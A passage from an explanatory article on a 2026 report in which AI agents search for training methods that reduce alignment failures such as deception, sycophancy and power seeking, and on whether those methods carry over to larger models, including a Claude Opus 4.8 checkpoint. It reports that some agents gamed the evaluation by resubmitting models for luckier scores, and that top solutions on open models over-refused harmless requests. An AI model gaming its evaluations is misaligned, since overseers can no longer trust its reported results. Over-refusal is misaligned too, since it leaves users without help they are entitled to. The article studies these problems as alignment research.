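For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. The methods reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison. The researchers excluded 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating, mostly by agents that resubmitted a model in the hope of a luckier score.

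In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner then used one leading method per failure to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gains on the hidden benchmarks persisted, and the larger models also did better under Petri. The methods therefore transferred to larger models, and in four of the ten cases the larger model was also from a different family. For power seeking, for example, they moved from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to a Phi model with 14 billion, the largest size in this test. The researchers had used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so those results may be slightly inflated, but they did not use Petri to choose.

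One possible reason for the success is that 74% of the methods the agents proposed drew training data from the target model's own outputs. When researchers apply such a method to a new model, they generate new data suited to that model. But EM posterior also used the model's own judgements, so using a model's outputs only helps if they contain the information the method needs.

A higher benchmark score did not always mean a safer model. The untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5 for deception, where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method reduced it to 5.4 and the winning method reduced it to 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error.

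The methods also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They still passed the capability check because it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a retitled version of the report, says only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability. This fits the data better than Anthropic's statement that they worked "without degrading capabilities".

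### A fresh search on Opus 4.8

Anthropic may eventually want Claude models to align their stronger successors. To test this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (158 against 156). The checkpoint had been through initial supervised training that included some alignment data, but it had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training.

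Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions on this checkpoint in about 60 hours. It could create training data but not change the training method. The winning solution used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint and a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This was a new search on the large model, and the report describes no attempt to apply the small models' winning methods to it. The result shows that an agent can find useful training data for a strong model, but not that a method found on a small model still works on a large one. The approach of letting agents propose, train and test also worked on the large model, though with a different agent, different tests and less freedom for the agent.

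The audit also covered a partly different set of failures. The ten dimensions in the report's description of this set-up overlap with the ten failures in the small models, and both lists include deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty. The audit's list adds self-harm and child safety, and leaves out prompt injection, power seeking and reward hacking.

The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because Sonnet 5 chose its best solution using the same audit and Chen and colleagues report no held-out test. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison favours the solution, because the released model's training has to cover far more than ten kinds of behaviour.

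Small-model results would have been a poor guide to this search, because they might have led a researcher to conclude that looking for better data alone was hardly worthwhile. In a sycophancy test on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, agents that could choose any data but had to use supervised fine-tuning closed only 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% when they could also change the training method. The contrast with Opus is only suggestive, because the tests on the two models used different measures and the fixed training method for Opus may have been better.

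Chen and colleagues also ran new searches on two larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Both became safer on all ten dimensions of the audit, but the solutions with the highest safety scores refused too many harmless requests. On GLM, the best solution that passed every check scored 21.6 on the combined measure, while a rejected one scored 48.0. The Opus search also rejected solutions that increased refusals of harmless requests, so its result does not come simply from refusing much more.

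### What the contrast can explain

| | Sonnet 4 trial | Larger open models | Opus 4.8 checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agents searched | A 4-billion-parameter student, on one chat task | Models with 2–7 billion parameters, on 3–5 benchmarks per failure | The checkpoint itself, on a Petri audit |
| What moved to the larger model | One method | One method for each of ten failures | No method |
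| Held-out tests | Mathematics and code on small models; preference data on Sonnet 4 | A hidden benchmark per failure, and Petri | None reported |
| Size of the jump | From 4 billion parameters to Sonnet 4, whose size is not public | 1.8 to 4.7 times, up to 14 billion | None |
| Result | +0.5 points, within the noise | Gains persisted | 65% of the gap closed, against 72% for the released model |

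The first two columns describe tests of transfer, and their results could differ for several reasons. The jump to Sonnet 4 was probably much larger, and it involved moving to a production training system. The tasks also differed, since one study tried to recover accurate judgements from bad labels and the other tried to change behaviour. The second study searched against several benchmarks at once, which may have produced more robust methods, although the first study's best method also worked on two new tasks after a search on only one. A single failure is also weak evidence about methods in general, because even if 80% of such methods carried over to Claude, a test of one method would fail 20% of the time.

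The base model's weak preferences are a more specific explanation for the Sonnet 4 result. Researchers could check for this problem before training a large model with EM posterior by measuring how strongly the model prefers one response to another and how often that preference is correct. This check would not show whether a method's benefits last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, as the effects of OpenAI's alignment documents had to.

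The Opus result makes transfer less important for a company that can search directly on its own model for 60 hours. Outside researchers can't do this with Claude, so they still depend on methods that transfer. Anthropic could test for transfer by applying the winning small-model recipes for deception and sycophancy to the same Opus 4.8 checkpoint and running the same audit. If the recipes did about as well on those two failures as the solution Sonnet 5 found, that would be much better evidence of transfer to Claude than either study provides.
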